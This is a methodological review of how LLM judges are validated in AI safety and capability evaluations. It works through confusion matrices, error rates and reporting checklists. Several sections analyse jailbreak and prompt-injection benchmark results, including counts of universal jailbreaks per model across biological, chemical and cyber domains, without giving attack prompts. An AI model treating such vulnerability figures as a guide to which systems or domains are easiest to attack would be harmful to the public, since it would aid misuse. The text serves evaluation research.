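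Because the Resilience Gap is a difference, it removes false positives that are equally common in both conditions. But the rates may differ, as Maple and colleagues report that responses to jailbreaks are harder to judge. If the false-positive rate were about eight points higher for these responses than for responses to plain requests, the whole gap of 7.57 points could appear without any change in the models' behaviour. The judges may also err in the other direction. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, and one explanation Maple and colleagues consider is that the judges failed to decode some harmful responses. They acknowledge that judge error may vary with the system, the hazard and the type of attack, and so may not cancel.

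Developers also present their safety results mainly as comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model's responses to difficult conversations comply with the company's safety policies, and gives earlier models' scores for comparison. It also cautions that "policies, graders, datasets, evaluations, and other measurement details evolve over time", so readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in older system cards. This caution is sound because, when failures are rare, a new grader whose false-positive rate is two percentage points lower would cut the judged failure rate by about two points even if the model hadn't changed.

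One result in the card shows when a ratio can be trusted. In a test of attacks hidden in third-party content, such as web pages, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% on the older model to 99.79% on the newer one, so failures fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If an LLM judge produced these verdicts, its false-positive rate on the newer model was at most 0.21%, so false alarms could hardly distort the ratio. A judge that missed half of the successful attacks on both models would still show an 18-fold reduction, although both true failure rates would be twice as high as reported.

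### Full counts in the AI Security Leaderboard

Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well leading models resist known jailbreaks in five domains. They call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one domain. Among 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks, they found 63 universal ones for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

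The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scores each response on how far it complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An attack counts as successful only if all three scores reach their thresholds. This makes false alarms rare, but the judge misses a harmful response if any one score falls short.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses. The published figures give the following confusion matrix:

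| | Judge: success | Judge: no success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People: success** | 188 | 58 | 246 |
| **People: no success** | 8 | 346 | 354 |
| **Total** | 196 | 404 | 600 |

The judge's kappa with the human labels is 0.77, close to the 0.80 that two annotators reached with each other on a fifth of the sample. The counts show that the judge missed almost a quarter of the successful attacks but almost never counted a failed attack as successful. A report that gave only the two kappas would leave out this imbalance and suggest that the judge is nearly as good as a person.

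### What the errors mean for universal jailbreaks

The error rates differ between domains, which matters because the leaderboard counts universal jailbreaks separately in each one. The last column gives the true success rate that a jailbreak would need for the judge to put it at 75% on average, if these error rates applied to every jailbreak:

| Domain | Successes missed | False alarms | True success rate needed |
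|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 20 of 60 (33.3%) | 0 of 20 | Not reachable |
| Explosives | 14 of 52 (26.9%) | 1 of 85 | Not reachable |
| Radiological and nuclear | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 2 of 91 | 97% |
| Chemical | 8 of 42 (19.0%) | 5 of 66 | 92% |
| Cyber | 5 of 44 (11.4%) | 0 of 92 | 85% |

In biology, a jailbreak that worked on every request would be judged to work on only 67% of them, and would usually not count as universal.

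The error rates evidently don't apply to every jailbreak, because Timm and colleagues found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also found ten for biology on the older Grok 4.3 when an expert chose the combinations. The judge probably misses more successes when a jailbreak produces partial answers than when it reliably produces complete ones.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four current models, but the judge missed a larger share of successes in biology than in any other domain. Finding none is therefore weaker evidence of safety in biology than it would be in cyber.

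The positive findings are much more reliable. Even in the chemical domain, which had the highest false-positive rate, a jailbreak with a judged success rate of 75% must truly succeed on at least about 73% of requests. The judge's errors could easily cause a universal jailbreak to be missed, but they are very unlikely to make a jailbreak look universal when it isn't. Timm and colleagues note that there may be more jailbreaks than they found.

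### How the leaderboard's sample affects its error rates

The 600 responses come from two samples. The researchers selected 400 from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro so that about half had a verdict of "success". They took the other 200 at random, 100 each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rarely complied. The judge agreed with people on 84% of the first sample and 99% of the second, so the pooled agreement of 89.0% depends on the relative sizes of the two samples.

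All 246 successful attacks come from the first sample, so the false-negative rate is subject to the verification bias described earlier. Of the 194 responses that the judge flagged, 97% were successes, but so were 28% of the 206 it passed. This is roughly what those two shares would imply if the judge flagged fewer of the two models' responses:

| Share flagged | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | True success rate |
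|---|---|---|---|
| 48.5%, as in the sample | 24% | 4% | 62% |
| 20% | 54% | 1% | 42% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.5% | 35% |

The calculation is approximate because the researchers also balanced the sample by model, domain and dataset. But if the judge flagged far fewer than half of the responses in the runs they sampled from, it missed much more than a quarter of the successes.

The published rates also follow a second look at the 84 responses on which the judge and the first annotator disagreed. Reviewers relabelled these without seeing the judge's verdict or the first label. They overturned 18 of the first labels, including 16 of the 74 apparent misses:

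| | First labels | After the review |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| False-negative rate | 28.5% | 23.6% |
| False-positive rate | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Hiding the verdicts prevented reviewers from deferring to the judge, but it didn't remove the bias of discrepant analysis, because the reviewers didn't recheck the 516 responses on which the judge and the original labels agreed. If 2% of those labels were wrong, the agreement rate after a full review would be about 87.3%. Second annotators had labelled a fifth of the whole sample, which would have allowed a fairer check, but Timm and colleagues used those labels only to measure agreement between annotators. They publish the error rates from before and after the review, so readers can see how much the rates changed.

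The review changed the results most for GPT-5.5. The first annotators had labeled five of its 100 responses as successful attacks, and the judge had labeled none of those five as successful, giving a false-negative rate of 100%. The reviewers decided that none of the five was a success, so a false-negative rate can no longer be calculated for that model.

Only one of the four current models on the leaderboard, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is in the validation set, which weakens the report's claim that the judge's errors don't affect comparisons between models. The false-negative rates are similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), but there is no rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

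The labels for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also give an upper limit on each model's true success rate that doesn't depend on the judge. Because the researchers chose the responses at random, finding no successes among 100 puts that rate below about 3% in the runs they sampled. Even with the first labels, GPT-5.5's rate would be only 5%. The judge's errors are therefore very unlikely to explain the large gap between these models and the other two, although a low average doesn't rule out a single jailbreak that works consistently.

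### Modelling differences between graders

All three evaluations compare systems, so they need evidence that the judge applies the same standard to each. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a statistical framework for testing this. The framework treats the grader's identity as one of several influences on a score.

For scores from 1 to 10, their basic model is:

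underlying score = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the system

Estimated cut-points divide the underlying scale into the ten possible scores. Bayesian fitting gives a range of plausible values for each effect. In one example, a person and an LLM judge score the same 100 responses, half from each of two systems. A single analysis shows both that the judge is harsher than the person and that one system is better than the other.

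Adding a term to the statistical model for each combination of grader and system tests whether a judge favours particular systems, such as those from its own developer. When there are many graders, a hierarchical version of the model estimates the average difference between people and judges, and how far each grader differs from its group's average. It also uses the other graders' scores to make estimates for graders with few scores less erratic.

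The framework can also separate a consistent offset from random disagreement. In another example, Krippendorff's alpha is below zero, which suggests that the graders' scores are useless. When Dubois and colleagues simulate the scores again with each grader's average harshness removed, alpha is much higher. The graders in this example are harsh but consistent, so recalibrating them might be enough. All the data in the paper are simulated, so the examples demonstrate the method but provide no evidence about real graders.

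SciIntBench includes a simpler check for favouritism. Meguimtsop and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 classed OpenAI models' responses as refusals 0.98 percentage points more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. For Anthropic models' responses, the difference was 0.10 points. Comparing two judges can't show which is biased. Adding the human labels would help in principle, but the audit contains only about 190 responses from OpenAI models. The difference between the judge's and the annotators' refusal rates therefore has a margin of error of roughly four points, which is too wide to detect a one-point bias.

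The framework can mislead when it is applied to yes/no verdicts. Judge A from the earlier examples has the same error rates on two systems, but it flags 5.6% of responses from the one that fails 2% of the time and 44% from the one that fails 50% of the time. Compared with human labels, the odds of a flag are 2.9 times as high for the first system and 0.8 times as high for the second. A model with a term for each combination of grader and system would therefore show judge A as harsh on the first system and lenient on the second.

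A small change avoids this problem. Instead of treating the human as another grader, researchers can use the reference label to predict the judge's verdict:

log-odds of a flag = baseline + effect of the reference label + effect of the system + effect of the label and system together

If the last two effects are zero, the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every system. A hierarchical version would suit the leaderboard's domains, some of which have fewer than 50 labelled successes. MLCommons could also use it to include the judges' errors in margins for individual hazards, once it has more reliable labels. But there are no confirmed successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so any estimate of the judge's sensitivity on those models would come almost entirely from its performance on Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

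## Validation in capability evaluation reports

Capability evaluations use LLM judges to decide whether an answer is correct or how good a piece of work is. Three OpenAI benchmarks from 2025 show how much validation can vary even within one company.

HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether responses to health questions meet each of the criteria written by physicians. OpenAI compared these judgments with physicians' own and reported a macro F1 of 0.709, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It also calculated macro F1 for individual physicians for comparison. Macro F1 doesn't show whether the grader is too generous or too harsh.

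PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate machine learning papers, and its judge marks thousands of small requirements as met or unmet. To validate the judge, PaperBench includes JudgeEval, a separate test set built from replication attempts that people had graded. A judge based on o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 on this set. Other researchers can use JudgeEval to test a newer or cheaper judge without collecting new labels.

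GDPval compares AI models' work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. Its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. These rates don't show whether the grader favours the AI more than the experts do, which readers need to know because the benchmark's main result is how often the AI's work matches or beats the professional's.

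### Errors measured in points

Many capability evaluations give scores instead of yes/no verdicts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared LLM graders with experts on four tasks. Trained graders had scored 235 school essays, and biologists with doctorates had scored 48 answers about laboratory techniques and 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA. The fourth task used the 596 HarmBench responses described earlier, each scored by how many of three people judged it harmful.

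The researchers measured each grader's normalised mean absolute error. This is the average distance between the grader's score and the experts', ignoring direction, as a share of the scale's width. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with a single prompt containing the whole rubric:

| Task | Scale | GPT-4.1's error | In points | Baseline grader's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 1 to 6 | 13.4% | 0.67 | 28.6% |
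| Biology answers | 1 to 22 items | 12.0% | Varies | Not tested |
| DNA orders | 0 to 6 | 3.8% | 0.23 | 12.9% |
| Harmful requests | 0 to 3 | 9.8% | 0.29 | 34.6% |

The summary's main figure, 9 to 25 percentage points, is the reduction in error compared with the baseline graders, so it depends heavily on the baselines. For essays and harmful requests, these were versions of Prometheus, a family of grading models that Dev and colleagues consider weak because they derive from older language models.

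A grader's mean absolute error limits how wrong its average score can be. If its scores are off by 0.67 points on average, its mean score for those essays is at most 0.67 points too high or too low, and it is off by that much only if all the errors are in the same direction. A correlation doesn't limit the error in the mean, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

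The same average error can come from frequent small misses or rare large ones. An error of 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 3 could mean that the grader is one point off on 29% of responses, or three points off on about 10%. The average also doesn't show whether a grader scores too high or too low, so the researchers chart each grader's signed bias as well. For yes/no verdicts, the normalised error is one minus the agreement rate.

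Like an agreement rate, the error can look good for a grader that ignores what it is grading. On the DNA task, four models with an automatically optimised prompt all had an error of 18.8%, and their test statistics were identical to four decimal places. Most likely, all four gave every attempt the same score. If so, a fixed score was only 1.1 points off on average, and the baseline grader's 12.9% is less impressive than it looks. Reports should give the error of the best fixed score alongside the grader's error.

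Reports should also state how they normalise grading error. The RAND report gives the error of non-expert human graders on essays as 15.9% in one table and 13.2% in another. Both figures correspond to about 0.79 points per essay, apparently divided by the scale's width of 5 in the first table and by its top score of 6 in the second.

Those non-experts were three administrative assistants, who each graded 47 essays. Three research assistants graded the biology answers. After allowing for differences between graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower than theirs on essays, which was statistically significant, and 1.5 points lower on biology, which was not. The report calls GPT-4.1's accuracy on biology equivalent to the human graders', but its power calculation shows that the study could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. GPT-4.1 was also much faster and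 cheaper, grading 47 essays in ten seconds for $0.19, while a person took five hours at a cost of $300.

The prompt made a large difference. GPT-4.1's error on harmful requests was 9.8% with the plain rubric and 46.9% with the optimised prompt.

### A weak category behind 86.5% agreement

A judge that sorts responses into several categories can have a high agreement rate and still be poor at recognising one category. In *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026), GPT-5-mini sorted 11,052 answers from question-answering systems into seven categories. The systems drew on retrieved documents, and in some experiments one document contained a planted false answer. The judge agreed with human labels on 86.5% of 384 answers, with a kappa of 0.795.

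Korn prints the full seven-by-seven matrix and the precision and recall for each category. Each calculation treats one category as positive and the other six together as negative. These figures give the following counts:

| Category | Human labels | Judge's labels | Both | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and confident | 210 | 199 | 189 | 90% | 95% |
| Correct, and flags unreliable sources | 16 | 33 | 16 | 100% | 48% |
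| Correct but uncertain | 13 | 5 | 2 | 15% | 40% |
| Hedges between answers | 56 | 63 | 47 | 84% | 75% |
| Incorrect but uncertain | 3 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 100% |
| Incorrect and confident | 57 | 61 | 55 | 96% | 90% |
| No answer | 29 | 21 | 21 | 72% | 100% |
| **Total** | 384 | 384 | 332 | | |

The judge recognised only 2 of the 13 answers that people labelled correct but uncertain. These misses barely affect the agreement rate, because more than half of all answers were correct and confident. If the judge had missed every uncertain answer, correct or incorrect, agreement would have fallen only to 85.4%. The judge's average recall is 75% when each category has equal weight.

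The 15% is based on only 13 answers, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 2% to 45%. Korn merges the uncertain categories with the confident ones for the main results, which is sensible with such small numbers. But the merger resolves only 6 of the 52 disagreements, raising agreement to 88.0%, so at least 5 of the 11 missed answers must have gone to categories other than "correct and confident".

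The category for answers that flag unreliable sources matters more, because it describes the study's ideal behaviour. The judge found all 16 such answers but wrongly included 17 others. Korn therefore treats the reported rates as upper bounds and estimates that the true rates are about half as high.

Halving is the precision shortcut described earlier, with the same precision applied to every system. The judge's false-positive rate for this category was 17 out of 368, or 4.6%, and its sensitivity was 100%, so the Rogan-Gladen correction gives different estimates. These are the rates when the knowledge base contained a false document written to discredit the correct sources:

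| System | Judged rate | Multiplied by precision | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 7.5% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| Agent that can search repeatedly | 14.9% | 7.2% | 10.8% |
| Model that reads whole articles in parts | 12.7% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Debate between several agents | 21.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |

Neither correction is reliable, because the judge's errors probably differ between systems. Without a planted document, the judge put 2.2% of the single-search system's answers in this category, less than half the pooled false-positive rate, and 17.0% of the debate system's. Some of the debate system's answers in this category may have flagged real conflicts between documents, but Korn also suspects that the systems' different output formats affect the judge.

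A separate matrix for each system would help settle this, but each would contain only about 96 answers. The exclusions Korn describes also imply that the 384 answers cover just 32 questions, with 12 answers to each, so the answers aren't independent.

### A judge that is stricter than the human

A multi-class matrix can also show that a judge is harsher than people are. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) asked three models with web search to write bibliography entries for 931 papers. It checked nine fields in each entry, such as the title, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct.

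Matching rules settled 93.6% of the fields as correct or missing. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite judged the remaining 1,472. It labelled each one partly correct, substituted (taken from a different paper) or fabricated. One person independently labelled 521 judged fields, some of them from later experiments with a tool for correcting entries:

| | Judge: partly correct | Judge: substituted | Judge: fabricated | Total |
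|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human: partly correct** | 252 | 16 | 44 | 312 |
| **Human: substituted** | 12 | 69 | 16 | 97 |
| **Human: fabricated** | 1 | 13 | 98 | 112 |
| **Total** | 265 | 98 | 158 | 521 |

Agreement between the judge and the human was 80.4% and kappa was 0.67, but neither figure shows that the judge was usually stricter when the two disagreed over whether a field was partly correct or worse. The judge gave a worse label to 60 of the fields that the human labelled partly correct, and the reverse happened with 13.

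Most of this strictness comes from how the judge graded a paper's type. In 37 of the 44 fields in the top right cell, the model had listed a paper under the catch-all type "misc" instead of "article", which the judge called fabricated and the human called partly correct. The judge also tended to treat a preprint's DOI as belonging to a different paper from the published version. Both are differences in definition, which the researchers could fix by changing the prompt.

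Kappa rises from 0.67 to 0.77 without the entry-type field, and to 0.84 without DOIs as well. These figures help to locate the disagreement, but the judge labelled both fields in the study, so 0.67 is the right figure for the published labels.

Readers can also use the matrix to check the explanation for the disagreements. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute 29 of them to preprint DOIs that the judge labeled substituted and the human labeled partly correct. The matrix shows only 16 fields of any kind with that pair of labels, so at least 13 of the 29 disagreements must have another cause.

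### Replacing the judge's labels in the headline

The citation study also tests whether the judge's errors affect its main result. Replacing the judge's labels with the human's on the 521 fields changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

This kind of check is useful because it shows how the judge's errors affect the number that readers will quote. The kappa of 0.67 is less worrying than it sounds because it describes only the hardest 6.4% of fields. Errors may also cancel out, or concern a distinction that doesn't affect the headline number. No agreement statistic can show this, because it doesn't account for how the evaluation uses the labels.

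This check, however, could hardly have failed. The headline figure counts fully correct fields, but the judge and the human could only label a field as partly correct, substituted or fabricated. All three labels count as errors, so a judge that chose among them at random would not change the figure.

The small sample would also hide a problem. Only 228 of the 521 fields came from the main experiment, about 1% of its 23,103 scored fields. Even if the human could have marked all 228 correct, accuracy would have risen by just one point. A better check uses the sample to estimate how the human would have marked every judged field, then recalculates the headline figure from those estimates.

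The same check is less reassuring for a number that does depend on the judge. The judge labelled 1.8% of all fields fabricated, 1.0% substituted and 3.5% partly correct. In the sample, the human agreed with 62% of the "fabricated" labels and also called 13% of the "substituted" fields and 0.4% of the "partly correct" ones fabricated. Applying these rates to all fields gives a fabrication rate of about 1.3%, more than a quarter lower than reported. This is a rough estimate because the sample wasn't a simple random one, but it shows that checking one result isn't enough to validate another based on the same labels.

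The comparison between models has better support. The three models stayed in the same order when the researchers dropped every field the judge had labelled, so the ranking doesn't depend on the judge.

Overall accuracy is more sensitive to one of the matching rules than to the judge, and a sensitivity check limited to the judge would not measure this effect. Under this rule, an author field counts as correct if the first author's surname matches. Requiring all the surnames to match lowers accuracy on that field from 90.7% to 79.6%, which would reduce overall accuracy by about 1.3 points.

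### Checking one model with another

Some researchers validate a judge with a second model instead of people. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, tested how well language models diagnose patients as information arrives in steps. Physicians wrote or reviewed the reference diagnoses, and GPT-4.1 decided whether each diagnosis from a model matched them. The researchers then had GPT-5.2 repeat the grading on 313 diagnoses:

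| | GPT-5.2: correct | GPT-5.2: too specific | GPT-5.2: too broad | GPT-5.2: otherwise wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1: correct** | 220 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 225 |
| **GPT-4.1: too specific** | 21 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 51 |
| **GPT-4.1: too broad** | 7 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| **GPT-4.1: otherwise wrong** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| **Total** | 248 | 29 | 8 | 28 | 313 |

The judges gave the same label to 84% of the diagnoses, with a kappa of 0.62. Choi and colleagues emphasise a weighted kappa of 0.78, which ranks the labels in the order shown. But the benchmark's F1 score gives credit only for correct diagnoses. When one judge labels a diagnosis "correct" and the other labels it "too specific", the weighted kappa counts one ninth of a full disagreement, although the diagnosis gets credit under the first label and none under the second.

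The paper also reports that only 0.64% of the verdicts reverse direction, counting the two diagnoses that one judge called correct and the other called otherwise wrong. But the judges disagreed about whether a diagnosis was correct in 33 cases (10.5%), and GPT-5.2 was more lenient in 28 of them. Using GPT-5.2 as the judge raises F1 by 0.08, slightly more than the gap between the two best models, o3-mini (0.72) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.65).

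The researchers conclude that the ranking of models is stable across judges. The ranking would stay the same if GPT-5.2 were equally lenient towards every model, but the comparison probably can't show that it is. The number of diagnoses and the share that GPT-4.1 accepted match the results for o3-mini alone, so GPT-5.2 seems to have graded only that model.

No human took part in this comparison, and the researchers leave a full human review of the judge to future work. The matrix therefore shows that the judges apply different standards, but not which standard is closer to a physician's.

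It also can't reveal errors that both judges make. When two judges disagree about whether a diagnosis is correct, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. It follows that:

average error rate of the two judges = half the disagreement rate + share of diagnoses that both get wrong

The two judges disagreed on 10.5% of diagnoses, and one of them must be wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate is at least half that, or about 5.3%. If they made errors independently and equally often, the average would be 5.6%. If both also wrongly accepted another 10% of diagnoses, the average would rise from 5.3% to 15.3%, but their agreement would stay the same. Agreement between models therefore gives a minimum error rate but doesn't show how far above it the actual rate is.

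The two judges are unlikely to make independent errors because both come from OpenAI and assess the same reference diagnoses. If an ambiguous instruction leads both to accept a vague diagnosis, comparing their verdicts will not reveal the mistake.

The RAND study suggests that relying on agreement between models can be risky. Dev and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write responses that deserved a particular score, to use for optimising prompts, and kept only those to which o4-mini gave the same score. An expert then checked the labels. Several prompts optimised on these responses did much worse on real responses graded by experts, including the one that raised GPT-4.1's error to 46.9%. The researchers suspect that the synthetic responses didn't represent the real ones. Keeping only the cases on which two models agree could contribute to this, since it removes many of the hard ones.

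A second judge is more useful for choosing which items people should label. For ASCENT, a physician could settle the 33 disagreements about correctness and check a random 60 of the 280 diagnoses on which the judges agree. If the physician found no errors among those 60, the judges would be unlikely to share errors on more than 5% of the 280. The 93 labels together could also be used to estimate each judge's error rate, which additional model verdicts cannot do.

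## Proposed reporting checklists

Several groups have proposed lists of what a report should disclose about its LLM judge. Most of these lists appeared in 2026, so there is little evidence yet of whether they work. Medical researchers have used similar checklists for more than twenty years, with modest results.

### STARD and GRRAS

STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a checklist for studies that compare a medical test with a reference standard. It first appeared in 2003, in two dozen journals. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, set out the current version, which has 30 items. They chose items that help readers judge whether a study is biased and whether its results apply elsewhere. Many of the items transfer directly to a study that compares a judge with human labels:

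| STARD item | Equivalent for an LLM judge |
|---|---|
| Whether participants are a consecutive, random or convenience series | How researchers chose the responses to label |
| The test, in enough detail to repeat it | The judge's model version, prompt and settings |
| The cut-off for a positive result, and whether researchers set it in advance | The score at which a response counts as a failure, and whether researchers tuned it on the validation set |
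| Whether the people applying the reference standard knew the test result | Whether annotators could see the judge's verdicts |
| Treatment of indeterminate and missing results | Treatment of ties, abstentions and invalid outputs |
| Severity of disease in patients who have it, and other diagnoses in those who don't | How blatant the failures are, and how many non-failures are plain refusals |
| Table of test results against reference results | Confusion matrix |
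| Estimates of accuracy, with their precision | Error rates, with confidence intervals |

The checklist item on severity and other diagnoses would have helped readers of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, whose published false-positive rate can't have held on the test set. If the report had said how many safe responses in each set were plain refusals, readers could have checked whether refusals explain why the rate differed.

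STARD takes the reference standard as the best available answer, whereas GRRAS (Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies) covers studies of how closely raters agree, whether or not any of them is right. GRRAS dates from 2011 and has 15 items, which include the number of raters, their training and experience, whether they worked independently, and estimates of agreement with their uncertainty. It has no item for a table of one rater's answers against another's, although it recommends publishing detailed results if possible. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* found the list very helpful and stresses that researchers should settle basic questions, such as who the raters are, before they collect data.

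Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013) followed GRRAS when they assembled 240 biopsies for a study of how pathologists diagnose breast disease (*Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*). They included extra cases of two difficult and less common diagnoses, and planned to adjust for this in the analysis. Three experts diagnosed every case independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. GRRAS had no item for explaining how researchers arrive at such a reference diagnosis, so Oster and colleagues proposed adding one.

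The validation of an LLM judge needs elements of both checklists. STARD suits the comparison between the judge and the reference labels, and GRRAS suits the annotators who produced those labels.

### What happened after journals adopted STARD

Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported 1.4 more items on average after the 2003 version of STARD appeared, and call the situation "far from optimal". The journal *Radiology* made STARD mandatory in 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use*, scored 39 of its studies from 2015 and 27 from 2019 on 29 of the items, and the median score rose from 18.0 to 19.5. *European Radiology* began encouraging authors to follow STARD in mid-2017 but did not require it. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2022), in *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic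 accuracy*, found that the mean score there rose from 15.1 to 16.3.

The averages hide large differences between items. These are the shares of studies that reported some of the items most relevant to LLM judges:

| Item | *Radiology*, 2015 | *Radiology*, 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 | *European Radiology*, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of participants | 38% | 96% | 21% | 50% |
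| How researchers sampled participants | 56% | 93% | 45% | 54% |
| Accuracy with its precision | 95% | 100% | 50% | 65% |
| Table of test against reference results | 5% | 11% | 10% | 19% |
| Treatment of indeterminate results | 28% | 22% | 17% | 6% |
| Reason for the sample size | 5% | 11% | 7% | 4% |

After STARD became mandatory, nearly every study in *Radiology* included a flow diagram, but only 3 of 27 printed the table of counts. The increase in studies printing that table is small enough to be due to chance in both journals. Researchers who already report sensitivity and specificity may think the table is redundant. Neither study had a control group, so general trends in publishing may account for part of the improvement in the other items.

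When a study doesn't report the counts in its confusion matrix, later researchers who need them have to reconstruct them. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of AI diagnostic tools, did this using each study's sensitivity, specificity and numbers of patients with and without the diagnosis. Many studies didn't report enough figures to make this possible.

### Rao and Callison-Burch's eleven items

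The most detailed checklist for agreement statistics comes from Rao and Callison-Burch. In condensed form, their advice to researchers is:

1. Name the form of the judge's output, such as yes/no verdicts or scores from 1 to 5.
2. For yes/no verdicts, report at most one of the five equivalent correlation coefficients.
3. Report the agreement rate together with a measure such as kappa.
4. Print the confusion matrix, or at least precision and recall.
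5. If the people or the judge gave every response the same label on some criterion, report the counts and mark undefined statistics "NA".
6. State how each figure treats ties, abstentions and invalid outputs.
7. Report how often each of these occurs.
8. If a figure leaves out abstentions, report its coverage.
9. With three or more classes, give the weight that the statistic assigns to each kind of disagreement.
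10. State whether a figure pools all decisions or averages over criteria or responses.
11. For a panel of judges, report one measure of agreement between them and a confusion matrix for each judge.

Item 5 matters for rare failures. If people find no examples of a violation, the correlation between their labels and the judge's is undefined. Researchers might then leave that violation out of an average or count its correlation as zero, and the two choices give different averages.

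Item 11 calls for only one measure of agreement because the common ones are nearly identical on yes/no verdicts. For R judges and N responses, two popular coefficients have an exact relationship:

Krippendorff's alpha = Fleiss' kappa + (1 − Fleiss' kappa) / (N × R)

With three judges, 100 responses and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6, Krippendorff's alpha is 0.6013, so reporting both adds almost no information.

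The fallback in item 4 is too weak for safety evaluations, because precision and recall don't determine the false-positive rate. Suppose both are 90% on a validation set of 1,000 responses. If 500 of the responses are failures, the judge has wrongly flagged 50 of the 500 non-failures, or 10%. If only 100 are failures, it has wrongly flagged 10 of 900, or 1.1%. A reader who knows only the precision and recall can't tell these two judges apart, but the first would add about nine percentage points more to the judged failure rate of a model that rarely fails.

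The checklist also has no item on how researchers chose the responses to label, how closely annotators agreed, or which model and prompt served as the judge. It assumes that the human labels are reliable, which Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge is doubtful for subjective tasks. It omits margins of error too, although elsewhere in the paper Rao and Callison-Burch recommend calculating them by resampling whole responses instead of single decisions.

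### Norman and colleagues' protocol

Norman and colleagues propose a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" of five steps to complete before using a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha alongside the agreement rate, and make it the headline figure.
2. Show the judge each pair of responses in both orders and report its position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, the setting that minimises randomness, with caching off so that the judge generates each verdict afresh.
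4. Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.
5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The protocol is for judges that compare two responses. Steps 2 and 5 don't apply to a judge that labels one response at a time, as most safety judges do. The limit of 0.10 is loose, since it allows the first response to win almost 60% of the time.

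Step 4 follows from the finding that judges change rank between benchmarks, which is a good reason not to choose a judge from a single leaderboard. But the responses in a public benchmark differ from those in the evaluation's own test set, and the benchmark usually requires a different prompt, so good results on two benchmarks don't replace labels from the test set.

### Advice that starts from the failure rate

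Other proposals focus on the evaluation's result instead of the judge's agreement with people. Lee and colleagues mainly advise reporting the Rogan-Gladen estimate instead of the raw judged rate, with an interval that covers the uncertainty from both the test set and the validation set, though they don't offer a numbered checklist. They also publish Python code for the calculation, which takes the size of the test set, the share of responses the judge flagged, the judge's two error rates and the number of labels in each class. Researchers who follow this method therefore have everything they need to report a confusion matrix.

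Fiedler proposes a seven-item checklist. Reports should state whether a result is raw or corrected, and whether it describes one model or compares several. They should state how many labels were used and whether these come from every evaluated model or only one. They should also explain which sources of randomness the confidence intervals cover, such as the choice of test responses, the choice of labelled responses or repeated runs of the judge. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J with intervals and, for comparisons, the difference in J between models. The last recommendation is to make a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models, instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

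Reports should compare a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately across models, because a small difference in J isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for two models. Suppose a judge performs like judge A from the earlier examples on one model and like judge B on another. J is 0.80 in both cases, but if both models fail 2% of the time, the judge would report failure rates of 5.6% for one and 17.6% for the other.

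### Guidelines for particular fields

In their scoping review of 49 healthcare studies, Li and colleagues propose MedJUDGE, a conceptual framework organised around validity, safety and accountability, with three tiers of clinical risk. They propose it partly because a judge and the model it grades may share gaps in medical knowledge, particularly if both come from the same model family. None of the 49 studies tested whether the judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

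*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) covers LLM judges as one of seven ways researchers use language models. It presents eight guidelines agreed on by 22 researchers and divides its advice into requirements ("must") and recommendations ("should"). The guidelines include validating a model's outputs against human judgement, reporting its version and configuration, documenting prompts, and adding an open model as a baseline.

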